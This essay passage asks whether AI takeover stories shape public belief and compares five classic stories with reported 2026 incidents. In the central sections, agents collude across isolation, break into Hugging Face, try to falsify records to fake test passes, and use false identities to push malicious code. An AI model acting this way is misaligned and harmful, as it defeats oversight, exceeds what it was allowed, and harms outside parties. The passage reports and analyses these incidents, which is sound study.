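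Science fiction fans can also be more enthusiastic about technology than other people. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist, mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable). Frequent science fiction viewers were more in favour of both, even though one of the best-known treatments of mind uploading, the series *Black Mirror*, shows copied minds being imprisoned and tormented. People who felt more immersed in science fiction were also more likely to expect that someone would develop these technologies. This finding is equally consistent with transportation and with the idea that people who already like technology become more immersed in stories about it.

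Most of these surveys also use a crude measure of viewing. Someone who watches *Star Trek* every night would give the same answer to Brewer's question as someone who watches *The Terminator* every night. *Great Expectations?*, a survey about social robots, used a better measure. Its participants said which of 16 robot films and series they had seen and how well they remembered each, and rated the main robots from negative to positive. Without this detail, the influence of menacing machines and friendly ones could cancel out, and researchers would conclude that fiction had no influence.

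### Picturing a takeover without expecting one

Nearly all these studies measure support for a technology. A person could support AI research and still think a takeover quite likely, or oppose AI because it threatens jobs without ever thinking about takeover. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) got closer to beliefs about takeover by interviewing 60 Budapest university students in non-technical subjects, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT's release. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, and then asked separately what they thought would really happen.

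The students readily described a bad future of machine dictatorships and wars between humans and robots, and about a third simply named a film such as *The Matrix* and assumed the interviewer would understand. They had much less to say about the good future, and many described something like a smart home or a better robot vacuum cleaner. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them.

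But few of them expected what they had described to happen. Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six dismissed it completely. The rest thought it exaggerated real problems and tended to put anything like a machine takeover 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

This suggests that stories can strongly affect what people are able to imagine but have much less effect on what they think will happen. It could also explain why people give alarming answers to some polls without acting on them, since a question that mentions extinction can prompt them to recall a vivid scene. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may also dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film.

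The differences between the two sets of interviews fit Daniel and Musgrave's explanation. Before ChatGPT, many students had never used an advanced AI system, and several said they had used only basic assistants such as Siri. Science fiction was often the main source of their ideas about the future. The later group relied more on their own experience with AI and talked more about misinformation and jobs. However, these were different students, and both the news and the technology had changed. A sample of 60 young people from one city can't show how common any of this is, and people asked to imagine a terrible future may draw on films just because that is the easiest way to answer.

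### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch or read a story about an AI takeover and then measured how likely they thought one was. Several recent studies have some of the necessary parts:

- *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people wrote stories with an AI system about how their own lives would go under a different policy. One was about science funding (1,007 people) and the other about the security of satellites (894 people).
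- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group reads a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks from AI, with questions before and after. The articles are non-fiction.
- In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read one of four passages at random. One was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which he meant as a forecast.

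In the experiments with personal stories, people who had written one felt closer to the risk than people who had read an expert's short account of it, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Compared with people who had written about something unrelated, those who wrote about satellites shifted their policy views by 0.67 standard deviations, a large effect, while those who wrote about science funding shifted by only 0.10, which could be chance. A story can therefore make a risk feel near without changing what people want done about it. Writing about one's own life is also more involved than watching a film, so a film might well have less effect.

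A proper test of takeover stories would need at least four groups. One would watch a film in which robots openly revolt, and a second would watch a film in which a helpful AI system gains control without anyone noticing. A third would watch an equally gripping thriller with no AI in it, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of watching a tense film. The fourth would get the argument about concealment as non-fiction, because a story is only worth commissioning if it does something a plain explanation can't. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines changed people's ratings of existential risk without a story.

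The researchers would have to ask people how likely they think a takeover is by a given date and what form they expect it to take, since a film could change the second answer without changing the first. They would need to ask again after a month and after a year. To reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, they would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 across four groups. Brewer and colleagues lost 38% of their sample in six months. To allow for the same loss, the researchers would have to start with about 2,600 people and persuade them all to watch a film, which may be one reason nobody has run such a study.

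Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) suggest in *The Science Fiction Science Method* that experimenters have avoided simulating future technologies because it is hard to show that people's reactions in the laboratory resemble their reactions to the real thing. That difficulty would apply here too. A participant who fills in a questionnaire after a film about a deceptive AI system knows what the questionnaire is about, and might answer quite differently if a real system at their workplace began to behave strangely.

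If much of a country watched the same takeover film on one night, as Americans did with the nuclear-war film *The Day After* in 1983, researchers could also survey people shortly before and after, although viewers would still choose whether to watch. Either way, they would be measuring the effect of one more takeover story on people who already know several. To measure the effect of the first, they would need people who have never come across the idea, who may be hard to find. One of the students in Budapest told the interviewers, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

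## Do takeover stories describe the danger correctly?

The experiments suggest that stories are better at giving people something to picture than at changing what they expect. An accurate picture could still be useful, because people who notice something odd need something to compare it with. For most of the history of takeover stories, nobody could check whether the picture was accurate, because no AI system could do much without a person directing it. In 2026, several organisations published detailed accounts of AI agents that broke into computer systems, coordinated without permission or invented false identities. None of these incidents was a takeover, but they are the closest thing to a test that the stories have had.

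### How to score a prediction fairly

After almost any event, someone can find a story that seems to have predicted it. Suppose writers have made 200 independent predictions about machines, each with a 2% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one comes true is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and on average four will. People who hear only about those four will think the writers had foresight, although the other 196 predictions were wrong.

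Writers borrow from each other, so their predictions aren't independent. If the 200 predictions came from only 20 ideas, each used in ten stories, the chance that at least one would come true would fall to about 33%. But if one idea did come true by luck, ten writers would seem to have foreseen it.

To avoid this problem, a researcher would have to make several choices before looking at the events. The stories would have to be chosen by a fixed rule, such as taking every novel that won a certain prize, and the researcher would have to decide which features to score and what counts as a miss. Each feature would also have to be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "the machine hides its actions from the people in charge" rather than "the machine is dangerous," which could hardly fail.

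Some correct predictions also deserve less credit than others. Secrecy, like the war in *The Terminator*, suits a plot whether or not real machines behave that way. A correct prediction is better evidence of foresight when it makes the plot harder to write.

### A list made before the events

No published study seems to have done all this for stories about AI, but *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) provides a ready-made list of 115 fictional AI systems. The team analysed them to help researchers explain their work to the public, and finished four years before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents can't have influenced the team's choices.

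Six critics and one author from a Japanese association of science fiction writers helped write the rules for choosing the systems. They wanted a spread of dates and media, and works that had either influenced society or contained something unusual. When several systems were alike, they chose the original. The list runs from 1912 to 2019 and includes 55 works from Japan and 52 from the United States.

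Two experts scored each system from 0 to 1 on nine elements: friendliness, generality (the range of things it can do), consciousness, acting in a crowd, connection to a network, language, learning, physical presence and human shape. Their scores agreed closely. A statistical method for clustering similar systems then produced four groups.

| Group | Systems | Example | Network | Crowd | Friendliness |
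|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Atom in *Astro Boy* | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet in *The Terminator* | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The agents of 2026 were software without bodies, connected to networks and running in large numbers. The infrastructure group comes closest to this description, but it makes up only about a fifth of the list, and its members rarely act in crowds. Across all 115 systems, the average crowd score is about 0.11. Crowds are most common among the simple, inflexible devices of the machine group. Osawa and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones.

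The friendliness scores are more surprising. They average about 0.73, so the typical machine on this list is not an enemy. The average may be high partly because the list includes many Japanese works, whose robots are friendlier. A single score also can't distinguish a friendly machine from one that only seems friendly, and hidden-agent stories depend on that difference.

The groups depend on which works the experts remembered. Osawa and colleagues report that all the infrastructure systems date from 1970 or later, yet a 1950 Asimov story has computers running the world economy. They also didn't score why a machine takes control, how it does so or who finds out. Answering those questions requires reading the stories one at a time.

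### Five takeovers

The five works below were published between 1920 and 1984 and cover a wide range of plots. Anyone who picks them now knows what happened in 2026, so comparing the stories with events can show where the two agree or differ, but not how well the whole genre predicts.

In *R.U.R.*, an island factory sells artificial workers, called robots, to the whole world. The robots issue a manifesto that calls humans parasites and orders every robot to kill them. They need no clever plan, because they already do most of the work and governments have bought them as soldiers. The factory's directors hear of earlier unrest but grasp how serious it is only when a ship arrives full of the robots' leaflets. Harry Domin, the general manager, plans to make robots of different nationalities that would hate each other too much to unite.

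The four Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" must not let humanity come to harm. They conclude that humanity needs them, so they quietly damage the careers and businesses of people who oppose them. The world's leader, Stephen Byerley, notices small errors in the economy and suspects human saboteurs. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. By then people can do little to stop them, and Calvin isn't sure that they should try.

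In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles to keep the peace. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two machines begin to communicate in a language their makers can't follow. When the governments cut the connection, the machines use missiles to force them to restore it. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, understands the danger early, but he has built a computer that nobody can switch off, so the humans have to plot against it in secret.

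In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program to break into other computers. He gives it two goals, to gain more computing resources and to avoid detection, and then believes he has lost it. The program spreads from machine to machine for years before it contacts him. By then it controls most of the large computers in the United States.

The villain of *The Terminator* is less hateful than many people remember. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a defence network, came to see all people as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The machines wage war openly, but they also use deception. The robot that hunts Sarah Connor looks human, and it finds her by imitating her mother's voice on the telephone.

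| Work | Motive | Route to power | Visibility | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Resentment and a wish to rule | Robots already do the work and the fighting | Open revolt | The directors, too late |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Protecting humanity | People have handed over the economy | Hidden | Byerley sees errors and Calvin explains them |
| *Colossus* | Keeping the peace | People have handed over the missiles | Open almost at once | Its designer, who can't stop it |
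| *The Adolescence of P-1* | Growth and survival | The program spreads through other computers | Hidden for years | Its author, when it contacts him |
| *The Terminator* | Removing a threat | People have handed over the defence network | Sudden war, then robots in disguise | Nobody in time |

### What AI agents did in 2026

The largest incident began while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one particular weakness in a target program, and its instructions said that any other method would fail. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible.

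Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let the investigators read about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

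Most of these agents wrote, as they worked, that they wanted to know how the test would be scored so that they could fake a pass. These stated reasons may not fully explain their behaviour. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scoring system. An AI model produced this count, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date of Hugging Face's announcement, which comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

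| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but the staff on call advise that the test can continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI finds and repairs a break-in |
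| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent without knowing whose it is |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a second incident. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

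In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Other reports suggest that these were not isolated cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents by May in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, and some of those agents tried to hide what they had done. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers to a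 research task, although they had permission only to read the internet. The researchers could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, and think the episode was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

None of the AI agents in these cases gained control of a government, an economy or an army, and there is no sign that any of them were trying to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

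### What the stories got right

Concealment is the clearest match between takeover stories and what AI agents have done. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. But they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer that they thought would read the record. The investigators found little reasoning about how to hide from people, although some agents gave malicious files innocent-looking descriptions. OpenAI hadn't switched on the check that worried the agents, and the agents had already worked out the answers and could have passed by handing them in.

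The false identities in AISI's tests look more like fiction, since the agent was deceiving a person who could have stopped it. The machine in *The Terminator* uses the same method when it impersonates Sarah Connor's mother on the telephone. Yet the agent lied to complete a cybersecurity challenge, whereas Asimov's Machines hide their actions to keep running the world. AISI also can't tell how far the agent understood that the people were real.

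Stories about machines that take their instructions too literally describe the danger less accurately than they first seem to. Colossus follows its orders to keep the peace, whereas OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways around their orders to use one method. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where HF stands for Hugging Face. These agents pursued a passing score at the expense of their instructions. In both the stories and the tests, though, the trouble came from an aim that people had supplied and didn't require the machine to have a wish for power.

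The stories were also right that people may recognize the danger late. Byerley sees the evidence but blames human saboteurs. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June but treated it as no reason to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In both cases, people saw the evidence before they understood it. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and staff responded faster, stopping all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

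### What the stories got wrong

Most of these stories have one machine, or a few that act as one. Colossus and its Soviet counterpart merge, and P-1 remains a single program however far it spreads. The agents at OpenAI were numerous and poorly organised. Some became coordinators and handed out work. The agents developed rules for claiming a task or vetoing a plan, but still got into conflicts. Several raised false alarms and apologised. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, because the results might help the others.

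*R.U.R.* is closer to the truth on this point than the later stories. Domin plans to make robots of different nationalities because he assumes that identical robots would unite easily. About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of one research model, and they often understood each other's very short messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that being copies may have helped. So the idea of a single mind is not completely wrong, because a thousand copies of one model have more in common than a thousand people do.

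Nobody found evidence of hatred in the real agents. The robots in *R.U.R.* resent their masters because they partly stand for human workers, and Osawa and colleagues link them to slavery and racial discrimination. The real agents sometimes hesitated over ethics. One declined to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would have been manipulative. Such doubts rarely changed what agents did. One noted that the attack was outside its task but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." This reasoning is more like that of an employee who cheats because everyone in the department does than that of someone who hates humanity.

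The stories were also wrong to depict the danger as a sudden war. The trouble at OpenAI grew over two months from a request for a missing file, and it ended without a battle. Many agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest. One of the locked-out agents concluded that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

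In fiction, the person who works out the truth is often a brilliant scientist. In 2026, the people who helped included a security team that noticed strange traffic, a maintainer who wouldn't approve bad code, and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file in an isolated environment. No agent is known to have told a human what the others were doing, though the investigators found between three and six that considered doing so.

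### How well each story does as a whole

The table compares whole stories with the attack on Hugging Face, because picking the best detail from each story would make science fiction look prophetic. The comparison covers five features and counts "partly" as half a point. Some of these judgments are debatable, and someone who didn't know about the attack might have chosen other features.

| Work | Aim comes from an assigned task | Hides its actions | Many agents cooperate | People find out late | No open war | Total |
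|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| *Colossus* | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | 1.5 |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| *The Terminator* | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | 1 |

Every feature has at least one "yes", so someone who picked whichever story fit each feature could claim that fiction had foreseen the whole attack. The two hidden-agent stories do much better than the others, but this is weak evidence of foresight. If coin tosses had decided every answer, at least two of the five stories would still match on four or more features about 24% of the time.

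The difference between the stories matters more for public belief, because *The Terminator* is by far the best known of the five and has the lowest score. People who complain that films teach the wrong danger are right about that film, but not about the genre as a whole. "The Evitable Conflict" would have been a better guide to what happened in 2026, but far fewer people have read it.

### Is the likeness superficial?

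Some people think these comparisons make an engineering problem sound like a deliberate plot. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were only completing a task and might not have regarded what they did as cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also describes the attack as a by-product of attempts to solve the test.

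The records that Wijk and colleagues published in August contradict part of this argument, since many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. The rest of the argument, that the agents behaved unusually because people had set up unusual conditions, holds up better. In both OpenAI's and AISI's tests, the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the models have. Many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, which gave agents a strong reason to look for another way to pass. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some situations.

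The agents' language may also exaggerate the likeness to takeover stories. They learned to write from human texts, including fiction, so their talk of "sacrifice" and the "collective" is poor evidence of what they intended. The investigators add that the AI model they used to search the records may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators had too much material to read without its help, and they noticed no lies in its analysis. But Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might have missed one. Characters in hidden-agent stories are often in the same awkward position, having to ask for help from someone who may already be on the other side.

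Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes the likeness much more seriously. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects capabilities to keep improving very quickly and isn't sure there will be another warning before it is too late. Her figure is an estimate of how far events have moved toward a takeover, not how likely one is, and there is no agreed scale for measuring this. When the owners of a service threw the agents out, the agents waited for it to recover, so they still seem a long way from being able to hold power against people who want it back.

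However, the argument that AI agents would conceal their plans doesn't depend on malice, and Colossus is also completing a task. So the fact that the agents were only completing a task offers limited reassurance. Both sides can agree about why the agents cheated and still disagree about whether more capable agents with larger tasks would do something worse.

If impossible tasks were the whole cause, the behaviour should disappear when a task has a proper solution. In some of AISI's runs, however, an agent acted the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. But those were a few runs of one challenge, with safeguards off and open access to the internet. The terms of the OpenAI investigation excluded the question of whether the agents would have been willing to cause more serious harm in other circumstances, which would do most to settle the matter.

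## Do stories of hidden enemies improve detection or cause false alarms?

Investigators could work out what OpenAI's agents had done because the agents left written records. Characters in hidden-agent stories seldom have such records, so they have to judge their neighbours by how they behave, and the impostors behave normally. People in *The Terminator* can relax when nothing is attacking them, but in *The Body Snatchers* normal behaviour no longer reassures anyone, because a quiet street with friendly neighbours is also what a successful takeover would look like.

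### When the enemy looks normal

In Jack Finney's novel, Wilma Lenz is one of the first people to notice a change. She thinks her uncle Ira isn't really her uncle. In a passage Suits quotes in *Body Snatchers!*, she admits that his memories, words, gestures and tone of voice are all correct, and only the feeling behind them is missing. Forgetting something important would be evidence against Ira, but remembering everything doesn't clear him, because a perfect copy would remember it too.

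Don Siegel's 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* removes the usual ways of telling whether someone is an impostor. Patients who complained about impostors come back and say they feel fine, but only because duplicates have replaced them. A psychiatrist who blames the complaints on mass hysteria turns out to be a duplicate too. Norton (2016), in *Monsters Like Us*, finds that psychiatrists explain the fear away in most versions of the story. The last humans also have to hide their feelings to avoid capture, so a blank face doesn't prove that someone is a duplicate. Becky, the heroine, gives herself away by screaming when a dog runs in front of a truck.

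Siegel wanted to end the film with the hero, Miles, shouting warnings at drivers who ignore him. The studio made him add a hospital scene in which a psychiatrist believes Miles and alerts the FBI. In Reason's *Here Come the Pod People*, Jesse Walker argues that this weakens the film's paranoid vision, since in Siegel's version no authority can be trusted. The scene also gives Miles the independent evidence he had lacked. The psychiatrist changes his mind when people who have never heard Miles's story report a road accident involving a truck full of giant pods.

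### One film, several enemies

Critics disagree about what the pod people represent. *Invasion of the Body Snatchers (1956, Dir. Don Siegel)* describes the film as an allegory of communist subversion that also comments on the fear of anti-communist persecution. Others think it is about conformity. According to TCM, Siegel said that he and his screenwriter knew many friends and relatives who "were already pods", because they just ate, worked and slept. Finney, who wrote the novel, said he only meant to entertain, and the idea of writing a whole book to praise individuality made him laugh. The American Society of Cinematographers reports that the film's producer, director and screenwriter all denied having a political message.

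Viewers can't learn to recognize communists from a story that fits both communists and the people hunting them. They can take away the general idea that an enemy may be hiding among them, but they have to get their picture of the enemy from somewhere else.

The television series *Pluribus* (2025) has a similar premise. A virus of alien design joins all but a handful of people on Earth into one contented mind. An article in Stuff reports that viewers quickly connected it with AI, although its creator, Vince Gilligan, said he had the idea eight or ten years ago and wasn't thinking of AI. The infected people resemble AI in that each is helpful and can draw on everyone else's knowledge. But Carol, the heroine, soon knows who is infected and must decide whether to accept help from something she doesn't trust. That may be closer to most people's experience of AI than looking for impostors is.

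### Suspicion and skill

Hidden-agent stories could make people more willing to accuse others, or better at telling agents from innocent people. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory.

Suppose a social network has 100,000 accounts, and covert agents run 1,000 of them. Before reading a hidden-agent story, one reader catches 30% of the agents and wrongly accuses 2% of the other accounts. The table compares these results with what might happen after she reads the story. All the numbers are invented.

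| Reader | Agents caught | Innocent accounts accused | Accusations that are right | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story | 300 (30%) | 1,980 (2%) | 13% | 1.53 |
| The story makes her more suspicious | 600 (60%) | 9,900 (10%) | 6% | 1.53 |
| The story teaches her a real sign | 600 (60%) | 1,980 (2%) | 23% | 2.31 |

The last column, d-prime, measures how well she can tell the two groups apart. Imagine that every account gives her some impression of how suspicious it is. Agents seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. D-prime is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, we can calculate it from the two error rates:

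d-prime = z(share of agents caught) − z(share of innocent accounts accused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Before the story, d-prime is −0.52 − (−2.05) = 1.53. If the story only makes her more suspicious, d-prime is still 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. Her ability to tell the guilty from the innocent is unchanged, but she accuses people on weaker evidence.

Both kinds of story lead to 600 caught agents, but they differ in how many false alarms they cause. Extra suspicion catches 300 more agents but also flags 7,920 more innocent accounts, or about 26 for every extra agent. That trade-off could be a good one if an accusation leads to a quick check by someone competent, but it is terrible if the accused lose their jobs.

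### German spies in Edwardian Britain

Britain before the First World War is probably the best historical case, because spy stories were popular, readers reported people they suspected of spying, and historians can now compare those reports with German records.

The fashion for invasion stories grew out of George Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), in which German troops defeat Britain openly. Chesney wanted readers to volunteer as reservists, but *Staging the state of exception* (Morrison, 2025) reports that recruitment stayed very poor. *When can Fiction Change the World?*, an essay by a self-published novelist, suggests that the story may have had a slower effect, since both main parties were funding military preparations twenty years later. Many other things could have changed the parties' minds by then.

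In Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), two yachtsmen discover that Germany is secretly preparing an invasion from the Frisian coast. Because the claim was about a particular place, naval intelligence could send people to check it. According to Moran and Johnson's *In the Service of Empire*, the investigators found shallow water and too few roads and railways, and concluded that nobody could prepare such an invasion there in secret. The director of naval intelligence thought the novel was excellent but its war plan was rubbish.

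William le Queux's stories were harder to check. In *The Invasion of 1910*, which the *Daily Mail* began to serialise in March 1906, about a hundred German spies cut telephone lines and blow up railways before the army lands. The newspaper's owner had le Queux redirect the invaders through large towns, where more of the paper's readers lived. An official inquiry later found that a surprise invasion was impossible, but inspecting the coastline could not disprove le Queux's other claim, that Britain was full of spies.

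In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), William Le Queux wrote that more than 5,000 German agents were believed to be at work in Britain. His spies pose as waiters, barbers and landlords. To advertise the story, the *Weekly News* offered readers £10 for accounts of their own encounters with spies. Many readers wrote in, and Le Queux passed their letters to James Edmonds, who ran a small counter-intelligence section at the War Office.

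When the government set up a committee on foreign espionage in March 1909, Edmonds was its main witness. He reported 5 cases of alleged spying in 1907, 47 in 1908 and 24 in the first three months of 1909. Le Queux had supplied 5 of those 24, though the committee knew him only as a "well-known author". One case was a cyclist making notes near Portsmouth who swore in German when le Queux's car nearly hit him. Another was a Portsmouth hairdresser who took too much interest in naval gossip.

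Edmonds presented the numbers as a rapid rise in spying. But reports will rise when more people start looking for spies, even if the number of spies stays the same, as happened with the more suspicious reader in the example. Another warning sign was Edmonds's admission that neither the police nor the Post Office had ever reported a case to the War Office.

The committee still decided that there was "no doubt" about an extensive German espionage system, and in October 1909 the government founded the Secret Service Bureau, the forerunner of MI5 and MI6. Richard Haldane, the war minister who chaired the committee, may not have believed this. Less than a year earlier he had told Parliament that there was no evidence of a large spy network, and in 1909 he privately called the stories reaching the War Office "almost always ridiculous". Morrison thinks he gave way because public alarm was making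 it harder to improve relations with Germany and plan for sending troops abroad. The London Review of Books' *MI5 in the Great War* also describes him as giving in to popular outcry.

### How many spies there really were

Almost none of the spies the public reported were real. Moran and Johnson put the main pre-war network, run by Gustav Steinhauer, at no more than 20 poorly trained agents. Holman, in *Constructing the Enemy Within*, refers to a handful of spies. Le Queux's figure was therefore at least 250 times too high.

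The committee's conclusion looks even worse because there was almost nothing for it to find in 1909. According to the German records that Morrison cites, Germany had persuaded a few of its citizens in Britain to report on French shipping between 1903 and 1906, but they were reluctant to continue once Britain became the likely enemy. Germany didn't try to build a firmer network until 1911. Hardly any Germans living in Britain would join, so Steinhauer recruited criminals, most of whom sent back little of value.

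The historian Christopher Andrew, in *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau*, agrees that most of the spies of 1909 were imaginary. But he says that Vernon Kell, the first head of what became MI5, later discovered a real network working for German naval intelligence, which Andrew considers a significant threat. Andrew and Morrison agree that le Queux's thousands of spies did not exist, and disagree mainly about how dangerous the few real agents were.

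Kell began with much the same methods as the letter-writers. In the two cases he thought most important in his first six months, he suspected two Germans because they regularly drove to the coast and a third because of how he held the reins of his carriage. Another German said he was in Britain to study English, and an officer who dined with him found it suspicious that his English was already perfect. A man could therefore look like a spy for swearing in German or for speaking English too well, and if both bad and perfect English count against a German, his English is no evidence of whether he is a spy.

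These mistakes harmed people, because the bureau might get a suspect dismissed from his job even if it couldn't find evidence against him. It framed one actual agent, William Klare, by having someone offer him a secret torpedo report in a barber's shop and then arresting him with it.

Reading suspects' letters helped Kell more. As home secretary in 1910–11, Winston Churchill introduced warrants that covered all of a suspect's correspondence, whereas officials had previously needed a separate warrant for each letter. He also persuaded chief constables to cooperate. Andrew considers these changes crucial. In terms of the earlier example, they raised d-prime, because a spy's letters differ from an innocent person's far more than his accent or driving does.

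Spies were so rare that even fairly skilled amateur spy-hunters would have accused mostly innocent people. About 50,000 people of German origin lived in Britain in 1914. If all 20 agents were among them, and the public had the same error rates as the reader before the story, the public would have caught 6 spies and accused about 1,000 innocent people. With the more suspicious reader's error rates, it would have caught 12 spies and accused about 5,000 innocent people.

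The false alarm helped produce an agency that later caught real spies, which partly supports the view that stories prepare people. But the agency needed powers and evidence that the stories didn't supply, and a naval arms race might have led Britain to create one anyway. Cambridge University Library's *Spy Fever* names politicians, journalists and ignorance of German plans as causes alongside the novels. It is also hard to blame le Queux for the similar panics in Germany, France and Russia, which 1914-1918-online's *Spy Fever 1914* (2019) says led to very few convictions. In Germany, people hunting for French cars full of gold stretched wires across roads at night, and almost a dozen people died. Many Russians were already worried about spies because they blamed Japanese espionage for their defeat by Japan in 1905. War and defeat can cause spy scares without novels, though novelists can influence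 whom people suspect.

### Beliefs that survive every search

After the war began, the rumours changed, and some became almost impossible to disprove. On 18 October 1914, villagers in Great Missenden, north-west of London, dug up an abandoned coal-drilling site because they thought German spies had laid a concrete platform there for a siege gun. When they found no platform, they decided that the site was a secret base for Zeppelins. Their only evidence was some pipes, which they thought were for smuggling petrol.

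The rumour led people to look for a specific but false sign of spying. French and British newspapers had reported that German siege guns needed concrete foundations, and that spies had prepared these before the war. The guns actually stood on steel and timber, which the army brought by rail. But police in Willesden raided a German-owned sheet-music factory whose foundations were said to be very thick concrete, and marched its 22 German workers off for internment. A story that gives people a false sign can be worse than one that only makes them nervous, because they feel they have evidence.

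*The Times* made a subtler argument. When the home secretary said that there had been no German sabotage since the war began, the newspaper replied that this was no comfort, because sensible agents would wait for an invasion before blowing up a bridge. Some AI researchers use the same reasoning when they worry about a misaligned system that behaves well while people are watching. The reasoning isn't foolish, since competent agents might well wait.

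But while this argument gave *The Times* a reason not to be reassured by the quiet, it gave the paper no new reason to be afraid. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that saboteurs are hiding in the country, and that if they are, there is an 80% chance they would do nothing in the first ten weeks. After ten quiet weeks, the probability that they are there should fall to about 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If saboteurs were certain to wait, it should stay at 50%. It should never rise, because quiet can't be more likely with saboteurs than without them.

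### The dead internet

The nearest modern equivalent to le Queux's 5,000 agents is the "dead internet" theory. *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025), a survey of the subject, traces it to online forums in the late 2010s and early 2020s. Its supporters believe that bots and machine-written material have largely replaced human activity online and make the internet seem as if it is still full of people. Some add that governments or companies arranged this.

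The theory has more evidence behind it than le Queux did, because nobody doubts that bots exist. As the wiki posts by OpenAI's agents showed, AI agents have also used public websites without most people noticing. But figures that seem to support the theory often measure different things:

- Content: *Dream machine* (2026) cites an announcement by the music service Deezer that AI-generated tracks made up 44% of newly uploaded music in April 2026.
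- Traffic: the security company Imperva estimated that automated programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024.
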